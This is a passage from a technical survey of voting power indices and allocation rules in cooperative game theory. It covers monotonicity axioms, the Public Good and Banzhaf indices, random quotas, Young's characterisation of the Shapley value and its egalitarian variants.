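Suppose a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party have 40, 20 and 40 votes and decide by simple majority. Any two have a majority, but the left and right will not work together without the centre. The Myerson value, which is the Shapley–Shubik index of the game with these restrictions, gives the centre 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. The smallest party is the most powerful because no coalition can win without it.

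Napel and colleagues compare two players by weight only if the players would be interchangeable with equal weights. The heavier player must then have at least as much power. In the example, this requirement applies to the left and right but not to the centre, which has more links. A corresponding global axiom compares the same player in two games with the same links. The Myerson value and a similarly restricted Banzhaf index satisfy both axioms.

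The position value, which assigns power to links and divides each link's power equally between the two players it connects, violates both. In one example, eleven players stand in a line, and a motion needs three votes. The player in the middle has two votes, players 1, 2 and 11 have one each, and the rest have none. Players 2 and 10 are in mirror-image positions, but player 2, with one vote, has a value of 5/72, while player 10, with no votes, has 4/45. Player 2's vote makes the link to player 1 unnecessary, so player 2 gets no credit for that link, whereas player 10 gets credit for connecting player 11 to the rest. This violation does not come from unequal opportunities to cooperate, so the excuse that works for the centrist party does not apply.

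Other axioms concern the links. One requires that a player not lose power by gaining links. Another requires that a player not lose power when other players lose links, provided the first player can still take part in all the same connected coalitions.

### What happens when players bargain?

Bargaining models can test the claim that a heavier player should expect at least as large a share of a prize as a lighter one. Montero gives an example of a dominance violation in Baron and Ferejohn's model, published in Fara, Leech and Salles's *Voting Power and Procedures* (2014). The game has the same winning coalitions as [7; 4, 3, 3, 1, 1]. Player 1 strictly dominates players 2 and 3, since {1,3} wins and {2,3} does not. But if all five players are equally likely to propose, players 1, 2 and 3 each expect 3/11 of the prize, and the other two expect 1/11 each.

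Player 1 gains nothing from its advantage because players 4 and 5 look for the partners who expect the smallest shares. Players 4 and 5 can each win with players 2 and 3, or with player 1 and one of those two. If player 1 expected a larger share than either player 2 or player 3, players 4 and 5 would leave it out and its expected share would fall.

This result violates only the strict form of dominance. Montero also proves that if two players are equally likely to propose and one dominates the other, the dominant player's expected payoff is at least as high. The equilibrium therefore satisfies local monotonicity when everyone has the same chance to propose.

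Montero and Vidal-Puga (2012), in *A Violation of Monotonicity in a Noncooperative Setting*, present a different bargaining game that does violate local monotonicity. In the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change at any stage), a lighter player can expect a larger payoff than a heavier one. The players are all rational, choose their own partners and divisions, and differ only in weight.

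This finding is a problem for the view that a violation must reflect some difference between the players other than weight. It also challenges Machover, who considers violations unacceptable in a measure of either influence or prize shares. He could respond that the finding depends on a particular bargaining procedure, since he thinks no convincing bargaining model exists for more than two players. But he would then have no bargaining model to support the axiom for prize shares either. The finding does not affect the argument about influence, which does not involve bargaining.

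### What may a measure of a priori power assume?

The underlying disagreement is about whether a measure of power can assume anything about which coalitions will form before we know who the players are. Felsenthal and Machover think it must ignore the voters' interests and who gets on with whom, which lets us assess a new constitution before we know which parties and issues it will have to deal with. Braham and Steffen take this to mean that the measure must treat every coalition as equally likely.

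Braham and Steffen reply that equal likelihood is itself an assumption about behaviour, namely that everyone votes independently and is as likely to vote yes as no. They also distinguish information about people from information about the positions they hold. The bank's departments have opposing incentives whoever works there, so a measure can take the departments into account and still be a priori. Ignorance about individuals is also compatible with a theory of how people behave. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles for a society without knowing their own place in it, but they reached different conclusions because they made different assumptions about how such people would treat risk.

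Holler and Napel go further. Every established index averages a player's effects on different coalitions, and they see no right or wrong way to weight those coalitions without information about the players' goals and how the players pursue them.

Every index needs some assumption, but that does not make all assumptions equally suitable. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices weight coalitions differently, and both satisfy local monotonicity. The Deegan–Packel index and the Public Good Index violate it because they ignore a player's swings in coalitions that contain an unnecessary member. Anyone who uses these two indices to measure influence has to explain why those swings should not count, and the public-good argument is not a convincing reason.

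Braham and Steffen conclude that a measure of a priori power must respect voting weights only if weights are the sole resource in the game. They still consider local monotonicity a good goal for designers of institutions, who can pursue it by avoiding incentives that make some members vote alike. People who did not know which seat they would hold would probably choose a system that satisfied it. Braham and Steffen see this as a reason to want power to follow weight, but not to define power so that it always does.

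## What does it cost to guarantee local monotonicity?

Three approaches avoid the Public Good Index's reversed rankings, but each has a drawback. Anyone who likes the index's focus on minimal winning coalitions can mix it with the Banzhaf index or use it only for committees where no reversal can occur. The designer of a committee can go further and make power exactly proportional to weight by leaving part of the voting rule to chance.

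### Mixing two indices

Holler and Napel report a result by Mika Widgrén that the normalised Banzhaf index is already a mixture of the Public Good Index and an index that counts only the cases in which a player is critical in a coalition with an unnecessary member. In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], players are critical 25 times in total, and 15 of these cases are in minimal winning coalitions, so the Public Good Index has a weight of 60 per cent in the mixture. Player 1 has seven of the other ten cases and player 2 has three. Those three cases move player 2 above the players with 15 votes, who rank higher under the Public Good Index.

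Freixas and Kurz ask how much of the Banzhaf index a mixture needs to be locally monotonic in every weighted game. They mix the raw counts, before any rescaling:

Mixed score of i = α × η(i) + (1 − α) × m(i)

As before, η(i) is the number of player i's swings, m(i) is the number of minimal winning coalitions that contain i, and α is the Banzhaf share, between 0 and 1. Each of these coalitions also gives i a swing, so i's score is one point for each of them plus α points for each of i's other swings. Freixas and Kurz call the smallest α that guarantees local monotonicity the "cost of local monotonicity".

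In [2; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], player 1 can win alone, and any two of the others can win together. Player 1 has seven swings, only one of them in a minimal winning coalition. Each other player has five swings, all in minimal winning coalitions. If swings in minimal winning coalitions count 1 and other swings count α, player 1 scores 1 + 6α and the others score 5, so local monotonicity requires α to be at least 2/3. At α = 2/3, all seven players have the same score, although only player 1 can win alone.

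With n players in the same kind of game, player 1 scores 1 + (n − 1)α and the others score n − 2. To avoid a reversed ranking, the Banzhaf share α must be at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which tends to 1 as n grows. Any fixed share below 1 therefore produces a reversed ranking in some large enough committee, so only the Banzhaf count itself avoids reversals for committees of every size.

Unusually, separate groups such as {1} and {2, 3} can both win in this game. Ruling out such games lowers the required share. In [11; 6, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], where two separate groups can never both win, the share is 3/5. The general bound for games of this kind is (n − 4)/(n − 2). If exactly one side must win whenever the players split into two groups, the bound is (n − 5)/(n − 1). Both bounds still tend to 1 as n grows.

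These examples give only lower bounds, since some other game might need a larger share. Checking every game is impractical for large committees, because there are already 993,061,482 weighted games with nine players. Freixas and Kurz use integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each coalition has a variable that equals 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and linear constraints ensure that some set of weights and a quota produces these results. For a given α, they solve for the game in which a weaker player's score exceeds a stronger player's by the most. If there is such a game, they raise α just enough to remove the violation and solve again. When no violations remain, α is the smallest share that guarantees local monotonicity.

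The table gives the smallest share of the locally monotonic index in each mixture. The Shift index counts only the minimal winning coalitions that would lose if a strictly weaker outsider replaced any member.

| Mixture and games allowed | 5 players | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf with Public Good, all weighted games | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 3/4 | 7/9 |
| The same, if separate groups cannot both win | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 3/4 |
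| The same, if exactly one side always wins | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Banzhaf with Shift, all weighted games | 1/2 | 3/5 | 7/9 | 7/8 | 25/27 | 51/53 |
| Johnston with Deegan–Packel, all weighted games | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/5 | at least 11/25 | at least 1/2 |

Freixas and Kurz conjecture that the cost for the Public Good Index is exactly (n − 3)/(n − 1) in committees of any size n. Mixing Johnston with Deegan–Packel has a lower cost in small committees, but that cost is at least 1 − 6/n, so it also tends to 1 as n grows.

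The paper also mistakenly states at one point that the cost for the Public Good Index with seven players is at least 7/9. In the game it cites, [14; 9, 8, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2], players 1 and 2 have Banzhaf counts of 33 and 31, Public Good counts of 6 and 9, and Shift counts of 1 and 8. The Public Good counts require a Banzhaf share of only 3/5, while the Shift counts require 7/9. The paper's later calculations give the correct costs, 2/3 for the Public Good Index and 7/9 for the Shift Index.

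Freixas and Kurz recommend the mixtures for dividing a public good because they spread power more evenly than the Banzhaf index does. But a mixture is closer to the Banzhaf index than the shares in the table suggest, because the raw Banzhaf counts are often much larger than the Public Good counts. In the game with a quota of 11, player 1 has 33 swings and belongs to two minimal winning coalitions. At a Banzhaf share of 3/5, the Public Good count contributes only 0.8 of player 1's score of 20.6.

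A mixture rescaled to sum to 1 also violates global monotonicity, whatever the share α. When [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1] becomes [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], player 1 gains a vote, but its index falls from 1/2 to (2 + 7α)/(6 + 13α), which is always below 1/2.

### Committees where no reversal occurs

Another option is to keep the Public Good or Deegan–Packel index but use it only in games where it ranks players correctly. Both indices do so in uniform games, where all minimal winning coalitions have the same size. Of the 25 weighted games with four players, 16 are uniform, but only 20,079 of those with nine players are, or fewer than one in 49,000.

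Freixas and Kurz also prove the result for a broader class, which they call flat games. Each player has a series of running totals: the number of minimal winning coalitions that include the player and have at most one member, then at most two, and so on. A game is flat if, for every pair of players, one player's totals are all at least as high as the other's. At the first size where the totals differ, a dominant player has a higher total than the player it dominates. In a flat game, its total must then be at least as high at every larger size. The Public Good Index depends on the final total, so the dominant player's index is at least as high too. The same is true of the Deegan–Packel index, which gives more weight to smaller coalitions.

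The game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] is flat. Player 1 belongs to three minimal winning coalitions of two members, and each other player belongs to one. Across all sizes, player 1 belongs to three minimal winning coalitions and each other player to two. The game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] is not flat. Player 2 belongs to one minimal winning coalition of two members and player 3 to none, but once we include coalitions of three, player 2 still has one and player 3 has two.

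A simpler condition is a limit on the number of non-dummy players. Holler, Ono and Steffen (2001), in *Constrained Monotonicity and the Measurement of Power*, look for limits that make the Public Good Index locally monotonic. Under simple majority, the limit is four, however many dummies there are. The proof, also given in Steffen's *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power* (2002), lists every possible set of minimal winning coalitions. There are two such sets for three non-dummy players and five for four, and none has a reversed ranking. The result depends on simple majority, because [2; 2, 1, 1, 1] has four non-dummy players and a reversal.

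Steffen finds reversals in 5 of the 20 possible cases with five players, and in about 35 per cent of cases with six. He also proves that if all the players except two have equal weights, and separate groups cannot both win, the index ranks those two correctly relative to each other. It may still rank one of the two below the other players, as it does with player 2 in the game with a quota of 51.

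Some games without voting weights also avoid the problem. In *Complementary cooperation, minimal winning coalitions, and power indices*, Cao and Yang study teams whose players each have two scores, such as attack and defence. A team's level in each is its best member's score, and the team wins if its two levels add up to more than those of the players left out. The Public Good, Deegan–Packel, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices are all locally monotonic in these games.

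A researcher can keep the same index by applying it only to games that meet a condition guaranteeing local monotonicity, but a parliament may meet that condition after one election and not after the next. The researcher then has to switch to another index or accept that a party with more seats may be assigned less power.

### Making power proportional to weight

Power that is exactly proportional to weight is locally monotonic, but a fixed voting rule can rarely achieve exact proportionality. A small committee has only a few possible distributions of power, as Holler and Napel point out, so adjusting the weights usually makes power only approximately proportional. Zick, in *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games*, mentions changing parties' seat numbers to make their Banzhaf indices approximately proportional.

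Drawing the quota at random makes average power exactly proportional to weight. Shapley proved this for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1962, using weights that sum to 1 and a quota drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In any given order of joining, a player is pivotal if the quota is above the total weight of those before it but no higher than the total once it has joined. These totals differ by the player's weight, so this weight is its probability of being pivotal.

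Dubey and Shapley extended the result to the Banzhaf index in 1979. The same argument works for the absolute index because a player's probability of having a swing at a given coalition equals the player's weight. It does not work for the normalised index because the total number of swings varies with the quota.

If the quota can be below one half, separate groups may both win. Drawing it between one half and one avoids this and gives the same averages, because quotas of q and 1 − q give each player the same index, apart from exact ties. A few quotas can also be enough. Suppose three parties have 50, 30 and 20 seats:

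| Quota | Probability | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 75 | 20% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 90 | 40% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average Shapley–Shubik index | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average absolute Banzhaf indices are also 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the normalised ones are about 0.47, 0.31 and 0.21. Proportionality holds only on average, since party 3 has a veto on some motions and no influence on others, and party 1's index varies between 1/3 and 2/3. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) cites work that bounds the variance of the Shapley value under a random quota.

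Rotation is a more familiar way to use chance. Holler and Napel discuss a plan for the Governing Council of the European Central Bank under which countries would take turns voting, each for a fixed share of the time. Those voting at any time would have equal votes and decide by simple majority, so a country's average power would be proportional to its share of voting time. But the shares would still need to be justified, and a country with a large share would sometimes have no vote when a country with a small share had one.

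Holler and Napel object that their lottery for choosing a dictator would be just as proportional as a random quota. If nine equal voters decide by simple majority, each has an absolute Banzhaf index of 70/256, or about 0.27. Under a random quota, each voter's average index is only 1/9, the same as in the lottery. Power was already proportional under simple majority, so the random quota reduces everyone's influence without making power more proportional.

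In large bodies, proportional power may not require chance. Penrose conjectured in the 1940s that under simple majority, the ratio of two voters' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows. Ines Lindner and Machover found conditions under which this is true, but it can fail. Jelnov and Tauman (2013), in *Voting Power and Proportional Representation of Voters*, give a counterexample with an even number of parties that have equal numbers of seats and one more party with a single seat. If 100 parties have ten seats each and one has a single seat, any 51 parties have a majority and any 50 do not, so all 101 parties have equal power.

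Proportionality can also fail if one voter stays large while the others become ever smaller. Under simple majority, the Shapley–Shubik index of a voter with a third of the votes then tends to 1/2. If the small voters have equal weights, the large voter's absolute Banzhaf index tends to 1, because the small voters split almost evenly and the large voter nearly always decides. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* highlights such differences between the two indices.

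Jelnov and Tauman fix the quota and treat every division of seats among the parties as equally likely. They prove that the average ratio of a party's Shapley–Shubik index to its seat share tends to 1 as the number of parties grows. Under simple majority, the average is about 0.69 with two parties and at least 0.9 with ten or more. It was also above 0.9 in Dutch elections. These averages support proportional representation as a general system, but they do not guarantee proportional power in any particular parliament, or local monotonicity for an index that lacks it.

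### What should qualify an index for use?

Kurz, in *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications?*, does not think a violation of local monotonicity should disqualify an index. He considers four axioms essential for nearly every application: power is never negative, interchangeable players have equal power, the players' shares of power sum to 1, and a dummy has none. He points out that some indices satisfy local monotonicity just by averaging all the sets of weights that could represent a game. Anyone who thinks local monotonicity and the standard axioms are enough must either accept these indices or name a further requirement. Local monotonicity is therefore not sufficient, though it may still be necessary.

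Kurz also doubts that a complete set of axioms settles the choice of index. Researchers can find one for many indices, but it usually includes an axiom that looks designed for the purpose. He makes an exception for Peyton Young's characterisation of the Shapley value.

If a chair can pass a motion with the support of any one of 99 other members, the chair's Shapley–Shubik index is 0.99, but its Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices are both 0.5. In very large committees, these last two indices give the strongest player either 1 or at most slightly more than 1/2, while the Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston indices can take any value between 1/2 and 1. Kurz asks whether evidence from real bodies, such as companies with many shareholders, could show which pattern is correct. This would require a way to observe power without using an index.

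Extending to other settings also counts in an index's favour. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices extend to games about money and to votes with more than two options. The Public Good Index has no extension to games about money. Kurz takes an extension as a sign that a concept is meaningful, but not as a sign of what it is useful for. The fame of an index's inventor and the availability of software should not matter.

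Kurz would keep the Public Good Index, partly because it has a natural place among indices that count coalitions of different types. He partly agrees with Holler that its violations of local monotonicity may detect something special about a game, but he has "so far not seen any convincing explanation of what is detected". He would also like researchers to choose the properties they want in a new index and then search for formulas that have them, as he and Freixas did with mixtures. He thinks too few properties are widely accepted for now to narrow the search to a manageable family.

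## Which allocation rules reward a player whose contributions grow?

In a voting game, a player who gains weight that other players lose keeps all its swings. A game about money usually has no weights, but each player still makes a marginal contribution to every group, and a monotonicity axiom can specify how a player's share should change when these contributions rise. The Shapley value is the only efficient and anonymous rule that satisfies the strongest axiom of this kind.

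An example from de Clippel and Rozen's *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020) illustrates the contributions that monotonicity axioms compare. Three musicians can perform together but not alone. Musicians 1 and 2 would earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 would earn $600, and 2 and 3 would earn $400. The trio would earn $900. Musician 1 therefore contributes $800 by joining musician 2, $600 by joining musician 3 and $500 by joining both. The Shapley value averages each musician's contributions over all orders of arrival and gives the three musicians $400, $300 and $200.

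### Aggregate, coalitional and strong monotonicity

Three axioms differ in the changes they cover:

- Aggregate monotonicity: if only the worth of the group of all players rises, nobody receives less.
- Coalitional monotonicity: if the worth of one group rises and nothing else changes, no member of that group receives less.
- Strong monotonicity: a player whose marginal contributions to all groups stay the same or rise does not receive less.

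In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) credits aggregate monotonicity to Nimrod Megiddo and proposes strong monotonicity for comparing games that differ in more than the total available to all players.

Coalitional monotonicity implies aggregate monotonicity because everyone belongs to the group of all players. Strong monotonicity, in turn, implies coalitional monotonicity. If only the worth of a group S rises, each member's contribution to the rest of S rises by the same amount and its other contributions don't change, so under strong monotonicity no member receives less. The axiom doesn't guarantee this for a player outside S, because that player's contribution to S falls.

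Suppose musicians 2 and 3 could earn $500 as a duo instead of $400. Their Shapley values rise by about $17 each, to $317 and $217. Musician 1 now adds only $400 by joining that duo, so musician 1's Shapley value falls from $400 to $367.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Equal division satisfies coalitional monotonicity because each player's share depends only on the total and rises with it. But it violates strong monotonicity. Suppose two partners can each earn 6 alone and 12 together, and then the second partner's earnings fall to 0, which reduces the total to 6. The first partner still contributes 6, whether alone or with the second partner, but its share falls from 6 to 3.

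A rule can satisfy only the aggregate axiom. One such rule gives each player an equal share of the total, subtracts what that player could earn alone, and adds the average of what all players could earn alone. Everyone receives more when the total rises, but a player who becomes able to earn more alone receives less. Coalitional monotonicity excludes this rule. In larger groups, coalitional monotonicity can also conflict with the core, the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by leaving.

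### Comparing two players in one game

Desirability is the local counterpart of these axioms. Player i is at least as desirable as player j if replacing j with i never lowers a group's worth. A rule satisfies desirability if it gives i at least as much as j whenever i is at least as desirable. In voting games, this axiom is the dominance postulate. Musician 1 is more desirable than musician 2 because musician 3 would earn $600 with musician 1 and $400 with musician 2.

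Strong monotonicity and anonymity together imply desirability. The proof uses the same swap that Turnovec used for voting weights. If player i is at least as desirable as player j, then i contributes at least as much to every group as it would if the two exchanged roles, and the rest of Turnovec's argument also applies here.

Some authors use "monotonicity" for a different axiom, which Robert Weber used in work on probabilistic values. It requires that nobody receive a negative amount in games where a new member never lowers a group's worth. *Socially acceptable values for cooperative tu games* (Driessen and Radzik) uses the word in this sense. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does too, and adds that a player who never raises a group's worth must not receive a positive amount.

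Weber's axiom concerns the sign of a payment in one game, while strong monotonicity concerns how payments change between two games. Equal division satisfies Weber's axiom but violates strong monotonicity. Conversely, a rule that pays the Shapley value and then always moves $1 from player 2 to player 1 is strongly monotonic, because the transfer never changes. But it violates Weber's axiom, because player 2 gets −$1 if no group can earn anything.

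### Young's theorem

Young (1985) proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity replaces two of Shapley's original requirements: that a player's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of the player's shares in each, and that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing.

The Shapley value is strongly monotonic because it is an average of a player's contributions with fixed, positive weights. To prove that no other efficient, symmetric rule is strongly monotonic, Young needs only one consequence of the axiom, that a player whose contributions are the same in two games gets the same share in both. He called this weaker property marginality.

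The proof breaks each game into unanimity games. In the unanimity game of a group R, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of R and 0 otherwise. Every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a positive or negative number. In Shapley's cornfield, for example, the crop is worth 6 with the landlord and one peasant and 9 with the landlord and both peasants. This game is 6 times the unanimity game of the landlord and peasant 1, plus 6 times that of the landlord and peasant 2, minus 3 times that of all three.

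Take any rule that satisfies the three axioms. The proof is by induction on the number of terms in the sum:

1. If there are no terms, every coalition is worth 0. By anonymity everyone gets the same share, and by efficiency that share is 0, which is also the Shapley value.
2. Now suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value for all games with k terms or fewer, and consider a game with k + 1 terms. If player i is missing from the group in at least one term, delete all such terms. Player i contributed nothing to them, so its contributions are unchanged, and so are its share and its Shapley value. The new game has at most k terms, so the two are equal.
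3. The remaining players belong to the group in every term, which makes them interchangeable. They get equal shares under both rules. Both rules pay the other players the same amounts and pay out the same total, so they also agree on these players.

The cornfield requires three rounds of this argument:

| Terms in the game | Landlord | Peasant 1 | Peasant 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 for all three | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
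| −3 for all three, 6 for the landlord and peasant 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| −3 for all three, 6 for the landlord and each peasant | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

In the first game the players are interchangeable, so each gets −1. Peasant 2 makes the same contributions in the second game and so still gets −1, while the landlord and peasant 1 split the remaining 4 equally. Peasant 1 makes the same contributions in the third game as in the second and so still gets 2. Peasant 2 also gets 2, by the same argument with the peasants' roles reversed, which leaves 5 for the landlord.

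Pintér (2008) proves the theorem another way in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*. He changes the game one step at a time until all players are interchangeable, keeping one player's contributions the same at each step. To find musician 1's share, we first raise the fee for musicians 2 and 3 to $600 and the trio's fee to $1,100. This keeps musician 1's contributions the same and makes musicians 1 and 2 interchangeable. We then lower the fee for musicians 1 and 2 to $600 and the trio's fee to $900. This keeps musician 3's contributions the same and makes all three interchangeable, so each gets $300. Musician 3 therefore also got $300 in the previous game, where musicians 1 and 2 split the remaining $800 equally. Musician 1 gets $400 in that game, and therefore also in the original one.

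The theorem needs all three axioms. Without efficiency, a rule could give every contribution the same weight, as the absolute Banzhaf index does. Without strong monotonicity, equal division satisfies the other two. Without anonymity, a rule could add the players in a fixed order and give each one its marginal contribution on joining, or it could be a weighted Shapley value.

The theorem also supports SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain machine-learning predictions. SHAP treats a model's input features as players and divides the prediction among them, for example to show how much an applicant's debts affected the size of a loan. Its "consistency" property is a form of Young's axiom: if a feature contributes at least as much to every set of other features in one model as in another, its score must not be lower in the first. Lundberg and Lee claimed that consistency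 makes a separate symmetry axiom unnecessary. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, disproves this with a rule that adds features in a fixed order and scores each by how much it changes the prediction. If either of two features alone raises a prediction by 1 and both together raise it by 3, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2, although they are interchangeable. He also corrects the formula, whose weights should depend on the number of features present in the input, not on the number that could be present. In one of his examples, the original formula gives scores that add up to 1 for a prediction of 2. He then restores the symmetry axiom, restricts both axioms to the features present, and derives uniqueness from Young's theorem. Li and colleagues use "consistency" for a different condition, which concerns adding a player whose contribution is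 always the same.

### Does the theorem hold for voting games?

A characterisation that holds for all games may fail for a smaller class, because its proof may rely on games outside that class. Pintér shows that Young's theorem holds for several smaller classes, including games in which adding a member never lowers a group's worth. Young's 1982 proof covers games in which two separate groups never earn less by combining. Neyman (1989) found in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built from a single game and its subgames.

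The theorem does not hold if we allow only voting games. An index that assigns 1/n to each of n voters in every game is efficient and anonymous, and it is strongly monotonic because nobody's power ever changes. When players divide money, strong monotonicity excludes equal division because the total can fall while one player's contributions stay the same, but in a voting game the total is always 1.

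Requiring that dummies have no power rules out this index, but more than one index remains. In the glove game, [3; 2, 1, 1], player 2 has a single swing, at {1}. It has the same single swing in [2; 1, 1, 2], where player 3 can win alone and players 1 and 2 can win together. Strong monotonicity therefore requires player 2 to have the same power, x, in both games. Anonymity then gives each of the two weaker players in either game x, and the strongest has 1 − 2x.

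The strongest player in the glove game also has more swings than it would in a game where it needed the agreement of one particular player and the third were a dummy. Its power in that game would be 1/2, so x, the power of each weaker player in the glove game, can be at most 1/4. Anonymity and the dummy condition determine the power of every player in all other games with three voters, so any x from 0 to 1/4 satisfies every axiom. The Shapley–Shubik index has x = 1/6. The normalised Banzhaf index has x = 1/5, so it also satisfies the axioms with three voters, although it fails in larger committees.

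An axiom closer to Shapley's original additivity does work for voting games. Any two voting games can be combined into two new ones, one in which a coalition wins if it wins in either original game and one in which it wins only if it wins in both. The axiom requires a player's total power across the two new games to equal their total power across the two original games. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom*, call this the transfer axiom, but it is unrelated to the transfer postulate about gifts of votes.

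For example, suppose players 1 and 2 must agree to win one game, and players 1 and 3 must agree to win another. Player 1 has power 1/2 in each. If a coalition needs to win only one of them, the combined game is the glove game. If it must win both, all three players must agree, and player 1 has power 1/3. Player 1 must therefore have 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 in the glove game, which is its Shapley–Shubik index. Einy and Haimanko show that efficiency can then be weakened to the requirement that whenever one player gains power, another loses some.

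Levínský and Silárszky, in *Global Monotonicity of Values of Cooperative Games*, keep Shapley's efficiency and symmetry axioms but replace additivity with global monotonicity. The Shapley value and some others satisfy these axioms, but the normalised Banzhaf (Banzhaf–Coleman) index and the Public Good (Holler–Packel) Index do not. Both indices can give a player less power when only that player's weight increases.

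Turnovec's global monotonicity axiom is weaker than strong monotonicity for weighted voting games. Felsenthal's index, which counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, satisfies global monotonicity but violates strong monotonicity. It gives player 2 a value of 1/4 in [3; 2, 1, 1] and 0 in [2; 1, 1, 2], although player 2 has the same single swing in both games. Global monotonicity doesn't compare player 2's power in these games, because shifting weight from the other players to player 2 can't turn either game into the other.

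### If the total must not fall either

Under strong monotonicity, a player whose contributions all stay the same or rise does not receive less, even if the worth of the group of all players falls. Weak monotonicity guarantees this only if that worth also stays the same or rises. The two partners who earned 6 each therefore don't show that equal division violates weak monotonicity, since their total fell from 12 to 6.

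In 2013, René van den Brink, Yukihiko Funaki and Yuan Ju identified the rules that are efficient, anonymous, linear and weakly monotonic. Linearity means that shares add up when games do and scale up with them. The rules are mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division:

Share of i = α × (Shapley value of i) + (1 − α) × v(N)/n, with α between 0 and 1

These are the egalitarian Shapley values, which Reinoud Joosten introduced in 1996. They work like a flat tax on each player's Shapley value, with the revenue divided equally among all players. At a tax rate of one half, the landlord gets 4 instead of 5 and each peasant gets 2.5 instead of 2.

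Both parts of the mixture are weakly monotonic, so the mixture is too, provided α is between 0 and 1. If α were negative, a player would lose by contributing more to small groups while the total stayed the same. If α were above 1, equal division would have a negative weight, and a player whose own contributions did not change would lose when others raised the total.

*Weakly monotonic solutions for cooperative games* (Casajus and Huettner, 2014) proves that linearity is unnecessary with three or more players. Weak monotonicity therefore plays the same role in characterizing the egalitarian Shapley values as strong monotonicity does in characterizing the Shapley value. With two players, other rules are possible. For example, a rule could start from equal shares and shift half the difference between the players' stand-alone earnings to the one who earns more alone, up to a limit of $1.

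A mixture also violates Shapley's requirement that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, shows that this is the only one of Shapley's original axioms that has to change. If such a player must instead get a fixed fraction of an equal share, and the other axioms stay the same, only one mixture satisfies them all. Feys considers this reasonable in a society where members who cannot contribute may still be entitled to something.

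The weaker axioms allow many more rules. Driessen and Radzik use the fact that every efficient, anonymous and linear rule is the Shapley value of a modified game. The rule multiplies the worth of each group by a number that depends only on the group's size, and leaves the worth of the group of all players unchanged. The multipliers are all 1 for the Shapley value and all 0 for equal division. The table shows which multipliers each axiom allows:

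| Axiom | Multipliers for groups smaller than the whole |
|---|---|
| Aggregate monotonicity | any |
| Coalitional monotonicity | none negative |
| Desirability | none negative |
| Desirability and Weber's axiom | all between 0 and 1 |
| Weak monotonicity | all equal, and between 0 and 1 |
| Strong monotonicity | all equal to 1 |

Driessen and Radzik prove the two rows about desirability. Coalitional monotonicity has the same condition because a member gains from a rise in its group's worth exactly when the multiplier for groups of that size is positive. The local and coalitional axioms are therefore equivalent for these rules.

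The solidarity value, which Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik proposed in 1994, replaces a player's contribution to a group with the average contribution of all the group's members. Its multiplier for groups of k players is 1/(k + 1). It is coalitionally monotonic but not weakly monotonic. For example, suppose that in a three-player game, the amount player 2 can earn alone and the amount players 1 and 2 can earn together both rise by 36. Player 1's contributions and the total are unchanged, but player 1's solidarity value falls by 1.

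Feys describes the same class of rules by one number for each group size and measures how much of a rule's difference from the Shapley value an egalitarian mixture can account for. With four players, a mixture accounts for 99.6 per cent of the difference for the solidarity value, about 38 per cent for a rule that pays each player what it could earn alone and splits the rest equally, and about 1 per cent for the Banzhaf value. The solidarity value still violates weak monotonicity, so a close fit does not guarantee that a rule has the same properties as a mixture.

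Other researchers have weakened Young's axiom differently. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) characterises the Shapley value by conditions under which no group can profit from manipulating the game. One of these conditions is a weak form of coalitional monotonicity, which requires only that a group's members not gain in total when the group's worth falls. Some papers that build on Casajus and Huettner study weighted versions of the egalitarian values and how to divide the broadcasting revenue of sports leagues.

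### How do people divide money among others?

de Clippel and Rozen tested whether people's own judgements follow any of these axioms. In each session of their first experiment, three participants became recipients and the rest became decision makers. Recipients answered trivia questions to earn imaginary objects, such as shoes and bicycle parts, which had value only in matching combinations. The decision makers saw how much each pair of recipients and all three could earn together, and chose how to split the total. A single recipient's objects were always worth nothing.

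Each decision maker saw seven games and earned $1 per decision, however they split the money. One randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients received. In a second version, recipients got their objects by chance. In a third, the decision makers divided the earnings of hypothetical musicians, with all amounts ten times as large. The three versions had 286 decision makers in total. The analysis excluded 12 who had split the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable.

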